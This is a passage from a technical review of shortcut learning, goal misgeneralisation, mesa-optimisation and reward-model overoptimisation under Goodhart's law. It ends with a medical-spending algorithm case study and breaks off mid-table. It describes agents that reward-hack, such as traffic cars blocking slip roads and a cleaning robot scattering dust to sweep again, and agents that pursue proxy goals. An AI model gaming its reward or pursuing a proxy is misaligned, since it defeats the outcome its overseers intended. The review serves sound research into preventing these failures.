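Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data. They measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. The simplest feature needs one piece, since high values belong to one class and low values to the other. In their complex features, the classes alternate in bands, so a feature with seven bands needs six pieces.

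Each example had one simple feature that predicted 95% of the labels and dozens of seven-band features that each predicted all of them. Networks of several sizes scored about 95% on new examples. When the researchers randomised the simple feature, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the seven-band features and scored 100%, so the networks had enough capacity and data to learn them.

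This preference for simple functions is called simplicity bias. Here it lowered accuracy by five percentage points even on data from the same source, whereas the scanner tag does harm only at another hospital. Shah and colleagues found the same preference using pictures that placed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks classified these pictures entirely by the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle images alone.

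In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues explain how learning one feature can stop a network from learning another. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which for a yes-or-no label is log(1 + e^(−m)). The margin, m, is high when the model is confident and right. An example's influence on the next training step is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when the model is undecided (m = 0) but only about 0.007 once a shortcut has raised m to 5. The example still contains the intended feature, but contributes about 75 times less to learning that feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for this effect.

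Pezeshki and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network with two interacting features, making the stronger feature stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to the weaker one. Formally, dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0, where s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂* is the trained network's response to the weaker one.

One example is a chess book that marks the best move in every diagram with a red arrow. A network can fit the whole book by learning to find the arrows, and after that it makes no errors from which it could learn chess.

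In an experiment with 162,000 photographs of celebrities, a network learned to classify hair as blond or dark. Only 0.85% of the photographs showed blond men. Accuracy was 94.6% on average but 40.4% for blond men, the worst-performing group. The shortage of examples could explain this gap without gradient starvation, in which learning one feature keeps a network from learning others. But a loss function designed to prevent starvation raised accuracy for blond men to 83.2% on the same photographs.

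Simplicity is only one thing that makes a feature easy to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the training label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. In one experiment, the intended feature predicted 90% of the labels and the shortcut 85%, but the researchers made the shortcut's signal 64 times larger. The statistically best classifier makes some use of the shortcut, but nonlinear networks relied on it more than that classifier did, and deeper networks had a stronger bias. One network's excess reliance was 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, while linear networks were nearly unbiased.

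An image model can also favour a feature because it is larger. When a network classified pictures by the colours of a circle and a square, it relied too heavily on the circle if the circle was larger, even when the square's colour was more predictive. This may be one reason image models so often use the background.

Hermann and colleagues also derive a rule for a two-layer nonlinear network. Let a be a feature's availability and μ its average distance from the class boundary, in standard deviations. The network favours the more available feature if that feature also has the larger a × μ. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 85% and the intended feature 90%, their μ values are about 1.04 and 1.28, so the shortcut needs to be only about 1.24 times as available for the network to favour it. The rule depends on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias, not its size.

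### When the data leave the choice open

Sometimes several models fit the data equally well, and an arbitrary detail of training determines which one it produces. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification and use an epidemic as an example.

Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the daily transmission rate and D is the number of days people stay infectious. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately. The growth rate is 0.1 per day whether β is 0.3 and D is 5, or β is 0.15 and D is 20. Yet in the standard model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 6% in the first case and about 30% in the second.

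D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and other chance details of training. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. The copies had evidently learned different things, although the experiment does not identify which features each one used.

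### What newer work confirms and revises

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that learning a shortcut can hinder a small network from learning the true rule. The inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, a rule known as XOR, and neither entry alone predicts the label. The third entry is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

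The network's response to the shortcut grows exponentially from early in training. Its response to XOR also grows, but starts much smaller. Once the network predicts most examples confidently, those examples have less influence on training, which suppresses the learning of XOR, as gradient starvation would suggest. If counterexamples become rare enough as the strings get longer, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong. This happens even with enough data for the network to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

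If counterexamples instead remain a fixed share λ of the data, the shortcut's influence grows only until the network's confidence matches the shortcut's reliability, 1 − λ. After that, errors on the counterexamples counteract further growth. In simulations with enough counterexamples, the network eventually learned XOR but also kept the shortcut in a separate group of neurons.

In an idealised analysis of one neuron, the response to XOR then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of examples that are counterexamples. The rate is about 0.40 when λ is 10% and 0.09 when it is 1%, so making counterexamples ten times rarer slows the recovery about fourfold. The recovery may still take a long time. In one simulated run with 10% counterexamples, the response to XOR stayed suppressed throughout.

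This result makes simplicity bias look less absolute than it did in 2020, when Shah and colleagues found that networks never learned the better features. Memorisation may explain the difference. Shah's networks fitted 98% to 99.9% of the training examples, more than they could have fitted using the simple feature alone, so they had probably memorised the exceptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar used fresh examples at every step, so their networks saw no repeated examples to memorise.

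The amount of training data also affects which feature a model relies on. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as compression, in which the best model minimises the total bits needed to describe it and correct its predictions. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 bits of correction per label, while a perfect feature needs none. If the perfect feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the better choice after about 3,500 examples.

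The same arithmetic shows why the scanner tag is a harder problem. Encoding each label takes 0.61 bits with the clinical sign and 0.29 with the tag, so more data from the same hospital only increases the tag's advantage.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed and clean images to find where in a network the failure occurs. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and deep layers by losing the intended feature. Some remedies are based on the assumption that a network has learned the intended feature but gives it too little weight in the last layer, which these results suggest will not always be true.

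Pretraining on large datasets has not removed the problem in the models researchers have tested. D'Amour and colleagues took an image model pretrained on about 300 million images and adapted it 30 times to a standard recognition task. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 86.2%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points across the 30 versions, but on low-contrast photographs the standard deviation was 1.9 points.

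They found a wider spread in BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters. They pretrained five copies and adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The models' similarity scores always had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human judgements. But the correlation between how strongly the models associated each occupation with men or women and the real share of women in that occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

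Those models are far smaller than the leading language models of 2026. For models trained to predict the next word, *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that training on observed text produces identical gradients whether a model learns which things occur together or which things cause others. The argument is about what the training signal can determine, and it doesn't show how often large models actually rely on shortcuts.

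### The same failure in agents

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can make the same mistake even when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and during training it was always at the right end of the level.

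The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent's skills carry over to a new setting but it behaves as if it had a different goal. An agent that got stuck would show a failure of capability instead.

CoinRun passes all three checks for proxy collapse. The researchers measured how often the agent reached the coin, moved the coin away from the end of the level to see whether the agent would head for the coin or the end, and compared the results with performance in training. The agent did not ignore the coin entirely, since it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible.

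The agent had two learned parts, one to choose actions and one to estimate future reward, and they had learned different proxies. The reward estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there.

Colour, like position, can be a proxy. In a maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training had determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

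In goal misgeneralisation, unlike reward hacking, the reward is correct and the agent scores poorly on it, as the CoinRun agent did. The boat-racing agent that went in circles was reward hacking, because a badly chosen reward gave it a high score for doing so.

Adding counterexamples by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The scanner model would need far more counterexamples, about 22% of its data, because its intended feature is a weaker predictor than the correlated one. In CoinRun the coin predicts the reward perfectly, so every training level where the coin isn't at the end favours relying on the coin.

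When counterexamples to the correlation are rare in training, an agent can fail on all of them and still get close to the highest possible average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation remains possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst-case shortfall from the best achievable reward.

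### Proxies as internal goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) considers mesa-optimisers, which are models that search for actions that score well on an internal objective. Training selects such a model for its behaviour, so its internal objective may differ from the training objective. In proxy alignment, the internal objective is a proxy that produces good behaviour in the training environment.

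"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes two cleaning robots. One has the internal objective of sweeping dusty floors as often as possible. Sweeping makes floors clean, so the robot does well in training, but if it gets the chance it will scatter the dust and sweep again. The other robot's objective is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. Cleaning the floor is the easiest way to do that in training, but elsewhere the robot might vacuum the soil out of a plant pot. More generally, some action raises both the internal objective and the training objective during training, but later stops raising both.

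One reason training might favour proxies, according to Hubinger and colleagues, is that a model may behave the same way whether it pursues the proxy or the intended objective. If pressing a button is the only way to turn on a lamp, a model that maximises button presses acts exactly like one that maximises light.

A proxy can take less computation to use than the real objective. Evolution favoured reproduction, for example, but a child avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts, without working out how the injury would affect its chances of having children decades later. A proxy may also take less information to describe, and it may need fewer working parts, so gradual training could reach it sooner.

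These arguments about future systems are theoretical, and the CoinRun experiment does not confirm them. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralisation can occur in a model that does no internal search, and that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

### When a shortcut wins

Researchers define shortcuts in different ways. According to *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a shortcut adds information about the label beyond what the intended feature provides during training, but adds none after deployment. The scanner tag fits this definition, but running to the right in CoinRun does not, because the coin already determines the reward. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that a definition must compare features with one another, and it counts ease of learning as part of what makes a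 feature a shortcut.

The experiments and proofs suggest that a shortcut wins when three conditions hold in training:

1. The shortcut predicts the label, at least most of the time.
2. It predicts the label better than the intended feature does, or it is sufficiently easier to learn.
3. Counterexamples are too rare, or training too short, for the intended feature to overtake it.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), training a linear model favours a shortcut over an intended feature that is always right if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature, and α is the share of examples in which the shortcut matches the label. A shortcut that matches 95% of the time has to be more than about 1.11 times as strong as the intended feature, and one that matches 75% of the time has to be more than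 twice as strong. A shortcut that matches 50% of the time is not favoured, however strong it is.

The inequality compares how fast the two weights grow at the start of training. If the data include some counterexamples, a linear model trained for long enough will rely on the intended feature. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks have almost no lasting bias towards available features.

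A shortcut learned in training does harm only if its correlation with the label weakens after deployment. As long as the first hospital keeps assigning patients to scanners the same way, the tag will still predict the label correctly 95% of the time, and the model will outperform one that relies on the clinical sign.

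## When does optimising a proxy harder make the real outcome worse?

A shortcut does no harm until the data change. Optimisation can cause that change, because searching harder for high proxy scores turns up candidates and behaviour that were rare when people checked that the proxy worked. Whether the real outcome then gets worse depends on how the proxy goes wrong, and in some simple cases the outcome never gets worse.

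### Choosing the best of n candidates

Suppose an engineer generates n answers to a question, scores each with a proxy M, and keeps the highest scorer. As in Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional case, M = G + ε, where G is the target and ε is an independent error. Here G and ε are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The proxy has a variance of 2, so the best proxy score among 100 candidates averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. On average, half of that score comes from the target and half from noise, so the selected candidate's target value is about 1.77. Selecting by the target itself would give an average of 2.51.

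*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that the target's share of the winning score is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ε)). If the error had a variance of 4, the share would be one fifth and the winner's target value would average 1.12. Adding candidates still helps, but slowly, because the expected maximum grows roughly as √(2 log n).

The result is very different when errors are rare but large. Suppose the proxy equals the target for 999 candidates in 1,000. For the remaining one, a glitch adds an error of at least 100, and the chance that this error exceeds x is (100/x)². The table shows the winner's average target value.

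| Candidates | Choosing by the target | Proxy with normal errors | Proxy with rare, huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 10 or 100 candidates, selecting by the glitchy proxy gives better results than selecting by the noisy one, because most batches contain no glitch. With 1,000 candidates, 63% of batches contain at least one glitch. With 10,000, nearly every batch does, and the selected candidate is the one with the largest error, so its target value is no better than a random candidate's. An engineer who compared the two proxies only on small batches would therefore pick the glitchy one, which collapses on large batches.

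### When large errors win

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove when this happens in general. They model optimisation as keeping only candidates whose proxy score exceeds a threshold t, then raising t. If the target and the error are independent, the survivors' average target value falls back to the population average under three conditions:

1. The target has a finite average.
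2. The error is subexponential, which means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
3. The target's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's. Formally, tᵖ × P(G > t) / P(ε > t) approaches zero for some p > 1.

An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Subexponential errors are a slightly narrower class. The glitches above meet all three conditions.

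The survivors' average target value instead rises without limit if the target has no upper limit and the error's tail is light enough. The tail is light enough if P(ε > t + 1) / P(ε > t) approaches zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors.

The difference comes from how quickly extreme values become rare. Fewer than 1% of standard normal draws above 4 are also above 5, so a high total most likely combines a fairly high target with a fairly high error. With a heavy tail, an error slightly larger than an already enormous one is almost as common, so selecting for a still higher total increases almost only the error.

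Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the target only falls back to its level before selection. It cannot end up below that level if the target and error are independent.

### What happened with reward models

Researchers can use language models to measure these effects. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Engineers then use its scores to choose between a language model's answers or to train the language model.

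In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied what happens as this optimisation gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and check proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

One measure of optimisation is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which shows how far the optimised distribution of answers, P, has moved from the original one, Q. For best-of-n selection, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for 100 candidates and 10 for 60,000.

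With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed two formulas:

- **Best-of-n selection:** R(d) = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gains and β sets how fast they erode. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the peak came at 32 candidates, for example, the gain would be gone at about 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

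Larger proxy models and more training data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Independent normal errors cannot explain these curves, because with such errors the gold score would always rise with the proxy. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model might learn that length is always good and favour answers that are far too long. This is plausible, but the fitted curves do not show the cause. The experiment also cannot reveal cases where the gold model misjudges what people want.

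*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation.

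*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined how the peak gain in gold score depends on the amount of preference data. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidate answers per prompt. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M. A log M curve explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

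The paper's theoretical model explains why the gain grows slowly with more data. The gain cannot exceed σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the standard deviation of the gold score, K is the KL divergence, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt and M is the number of comparisons. If p is 1, using 500 times as much data (300,000 comparisons instead of 600) raises the limit set by the data by 37%, from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), more optimisation cannot raise the limit, but it can still exploit the proxy's errors.

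### When the error depends on the target

Heavy-tailed errors could explain why gold scores fall. Engineers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the trained model close to the original, but heavy-tailed errors would make this safeguard ineffective. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the original model are heavy-tailed, some policy (a rule for choosing outputs) gets an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence.

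Suppose the original model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. A new policy could produce rewards above one million once in every 100,000 answers. This would raise the average reward by at least about 10, with a divergence of only about 0.0003, even if those answers were worthless. If rewards are light-tailed, a small divergence allows only a small increase in average reward.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear to have light tails. One reward model's scores for 16,000 pieces of text written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but using the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a divergence of 13.35, far less than ordinary selection could achieve at that divergence. They could not search every possible text, so rarer and larger errors may exist.

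If the errors have light tails, independence is the assumption more likely to be wrong. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the target is standard normal. The error has a variance of 4 when the target is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level of the target and exact for the best candidates.

But candidates with very high proxy scores are almost all mediocre ones with large errors, so their average target value never rises much above 1. If the errors had a variance of 4 for every candidate, that average would grow without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because a mediocre candidate near the top of the range needs a smaller error to reach the threshold.) Making the proxy more accurate for excellent candidates therefore makes it worse at finding them.

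*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses two kinds of dependence between the target and the error. In one, the target and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among candidates whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold m, the average target value approaches m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The proof covers the case a > b, which guarantees that the target keeps rising. The numerator, a + c, is also the covariance between proxy and target. So under a joint normal distribution, the target keeps rising however hard people select on a positively correlated proxy. The correlation between proxy and target still shrinks towards zero among the top scorers, so a weak correlation there is not evidence of proxy collapse.

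In the other case, the target follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and low targets tend to come with large, heavy-tailed errors. The average target value of the options that pass the threshold m shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where a higher k means a lighter tail. If k is 3, raising the threshold tenfold cuts that average a hundredfold.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) linked harmful over-optimisation to heavy-tailed errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi's example also needs a heavy tail, but among heavy tails, lighter ones make the target fall faster. This happens because of how the error depends on the target, so knowing the tails is not enough to predict the damage.

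The highest proxy scores can also coincide with very high values of the target. If the target has a heavy tail and the proxy's error is independent with a light tail, the highest scores come mostly from high target values. The same can happen when one cause raises both, or when success on the proxy helps to produce the target. For example, citations are an imperfect measure of a scientist's contribution, but early citations can attract funding and colleagues who make better work possible.

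Training could have a similar effect if whatever makes a model more helpful also makes it more honest. Researchers would have to test this under strong optimisation, since a correlation among ordinary answers may not hold at the extremes.

### When the proxy leaves something out

Limited resources are one reason that optimising a proxy might increase its error and make the real outcome worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a world with several features that people value and a limit on how much of them is possible. The proxy includes only some of these features. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value.

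The proof is that if a feature the proxy ignores were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the original state could not have been the best one for the proxy.

Their example is a recommendation system with four valued features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The highest possible total is 20, reached when each feature is 5. If no feature can be negative, optimising a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, overall value rose at first but eventually fell below its starting level.

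This result depends on the assumption that improving one feature always uses resources that could have improved another. If community wellbeing kept people on the site and so increased advertising revenue, optimising for revenue would favour preserving it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the damage has no limit if a feature the proxy ignores can fall low enough and a compactness condition holds. The condition is that, for any level of value, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level.

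Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong, using the world of happiness (x) and beauty (y) in which the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy there always leaves no beauty and a total of about 4.25. This is slightly more than the starting total of 4 at (2, 2), but well below the starting total of 6 at (3, 3).

Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not distinguish harm from improvement. The unlimited damage appears only if the lower limit on beauty drops. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would reach about 4.32 and the total would be about −5.7.

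Compactness is too strong an assumption because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x+y))), which ranks states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Maximising happiness still sacrifices beauty, even though compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state with the highest possible true value, at least one ignored feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot produce the best outcome.
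- **Actual Balance:** some ignored feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now.

The start at (3, 3) meets Actual Balance, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but the start at (2, 2) does not. These conditions predict where optimisation ends up but not how soon the harm begins, which matters if people can stop early.

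Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the ignored features constant, or repeatedly changing which features the proxy counts. Neth objects that this requires people to measure or control features they left out because they were hard to measure. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when true value starts to fall. People then need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, but even that can be hard if effects are delayed.

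### Stopping before the outcome gets worse

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that does not require observing the true reward during training. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. Total reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so the proxy and the true reward each increase fastest in a fixed direction. The possible frequencies form a shape with flat sides, which limit how the frequencies can change.

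A two-dimensional example shows how walls can turn the path in a direction that lowers the true reward. Suppose the proxy is x + y and the true reward is 2y − x, whose directions are about 72° apart. Walls prevent y from exceeding 1 and x from exceeding 3. Starting at (0, 0), the steepest path for the proxy runs diagonally to (1, 1), and the true reward rises from 0 to 1. The path then has to turn and follow the wall at y = 1 to (3, 1). Along this wall, the proxy rises from 2 to 4, but the true reward falls from 1 to −1.

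Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward eventually fell as optimisation increased. That percentage includes even tiny falls, and it is not an estimate for real systems, because their designers do not choose rewards at random. A fall was less likely when the proxy and true reward pointed in similar directions.

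The stopping rule needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the two directions. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum. In the example, the proxy gains 1.41 per unit on the diagonal, which is the maximum, and 1 along the wall. If θ is 72°, the threshold is about 1.34, so training stops at the wall, just before the true reward would fall.

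This rule prevented every fall in the experiments but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it has to protect every true reward within the permitted angle. If the true reward had been 2x − y, which is also 72° from the proxy, following the wall would have raised it from 1 to 5. The guarantee does not hold if θ is too small, and the frequencies are hard to calculate in large environments.

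### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Another approach limits how far the model moves from behaviour for which the proxy is known to work. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start with a base policy, such as typical human driving. They count a reward as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

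This definition excludes rewards that were never related to the target. It is also narrower than the working definition of proxy collapse, because it excludes a policy that loses most of its early gains but still beats the base policy.

In one simulation, a few self-driving cars tried to improve the flow of traffic. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for journey time when people drive normally, but a policy trained to maximise it blocked the slip roads onto the motorway. Cars already on the motorway moved freely and raised the average, while those on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

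Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true reward improves. Let g be the improvement in true reward and p the improvement in the proxy, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then:

g ≥ [p − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how much the new policy changes the frequency of each combination of situation and action. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain p is 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4 and the other values stay the same, the lower limit is −0.25, so the theorem no longer rules out a decrease in the true reward. The training method therefore rewards a high proxy score and penalises √χ².

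The usual penalty on KL divergence compares the actions that two policies choose in the same situation, but small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the situations that the policies reach.

The χ² divergence also penalises unusual behaviour more heavily than KL does. If a policy makes some outcome 1,000 times as likely, that outcome counts as log 1,000, or about 6.9, in the KL average but as 999 in the χ² average.

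The table gives the true reward in five tests, where higher is better. Scores for traffic and blood sugar are in thousands.

| Test | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Usual KL penalty | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood sugar | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
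| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In every test, training without a penalty did worse than the base policy, and training with the χ² penalty did better. The χ² penalty's advantage over the usual penalty was large for blood sugar but small for the language model, where comparing situations makes no difference because the model gives a single response.

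For each method, these figures use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Engineers could not identify that strength without measuring the true reward. The language model's "true" reward was also the score of a larger reward model, which could be exploited with enough optimisation.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition. The underlying theorem applies only to policies that do things the base policy sometimes does. If a new policy does something the base policy never does, even a strong correlation provides no evidence about the result.

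## Where has proxy collapse appeared in healthcare?

The best-documented cases in healthcare come from wrong labels and shortcut features, not from optimisation pressure. Medicine is a good place to test for proxy collapse because hospitals often have a measure of illness, such as a blood test, that is separate from the training label.

### Medical spending as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, they apply such algorithms to about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) examined a widely used commercial example.

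The algorithm was meant to estimate patients' need for care, but it was trained to predict their total medical spending in the following year. It used the previous year's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the system prompted their doctor to consider enrolling them.

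Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They linked the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients to health records. They measured illness by counting each patient's active chronic conditions. They also used test results that reflect the severity of diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure, high cholesterol and anaemia.

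Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse test results at the same score. For example, their blood sugar was higher by a margin that earlier research associates with a 30% difference in death rates.

Yet the algorithm predicted cost, its label, about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. The problem was that health systems spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. This gap doesn't show up in average spending, which was higher for Black patients in the sample ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker.

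Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Black patients had lower spending on surgery and specialists but higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

To estimate how much the disparity affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated an algorithm without it. They repeatedly replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illness counts from the year being predicted, which would not be available in advance. The 46.5% figure therefore indicates the size of the disparity, not what a better algorithm would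 achieve.

This case passes all three checks for proxy collapse. The chronic conditions and test results measure illness separately from spending. The scores matched spending in both groups but not illness, so the model was tracking spending where spending and illness differed. Models trained on other labels were better at finding sick patients.

The illness measures are also imperfect, because they count a chronic condition only if a doctor has recorded it. If doctors diagnose Black patients less often, the true gap is larger than reported. The programme is meant to help patients, and health systems assume that the sickest will benefit most, but the study did not measure who benefited.

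### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, again without race, but each with a different label: total spending, avoidable spending (on emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They then tested the models on the third of patients they had kept out of training.

The table shows how much of each outcome occurred among the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, and what share of those patients were Black.

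| Training label | Total spending | Avoidable spending | Chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
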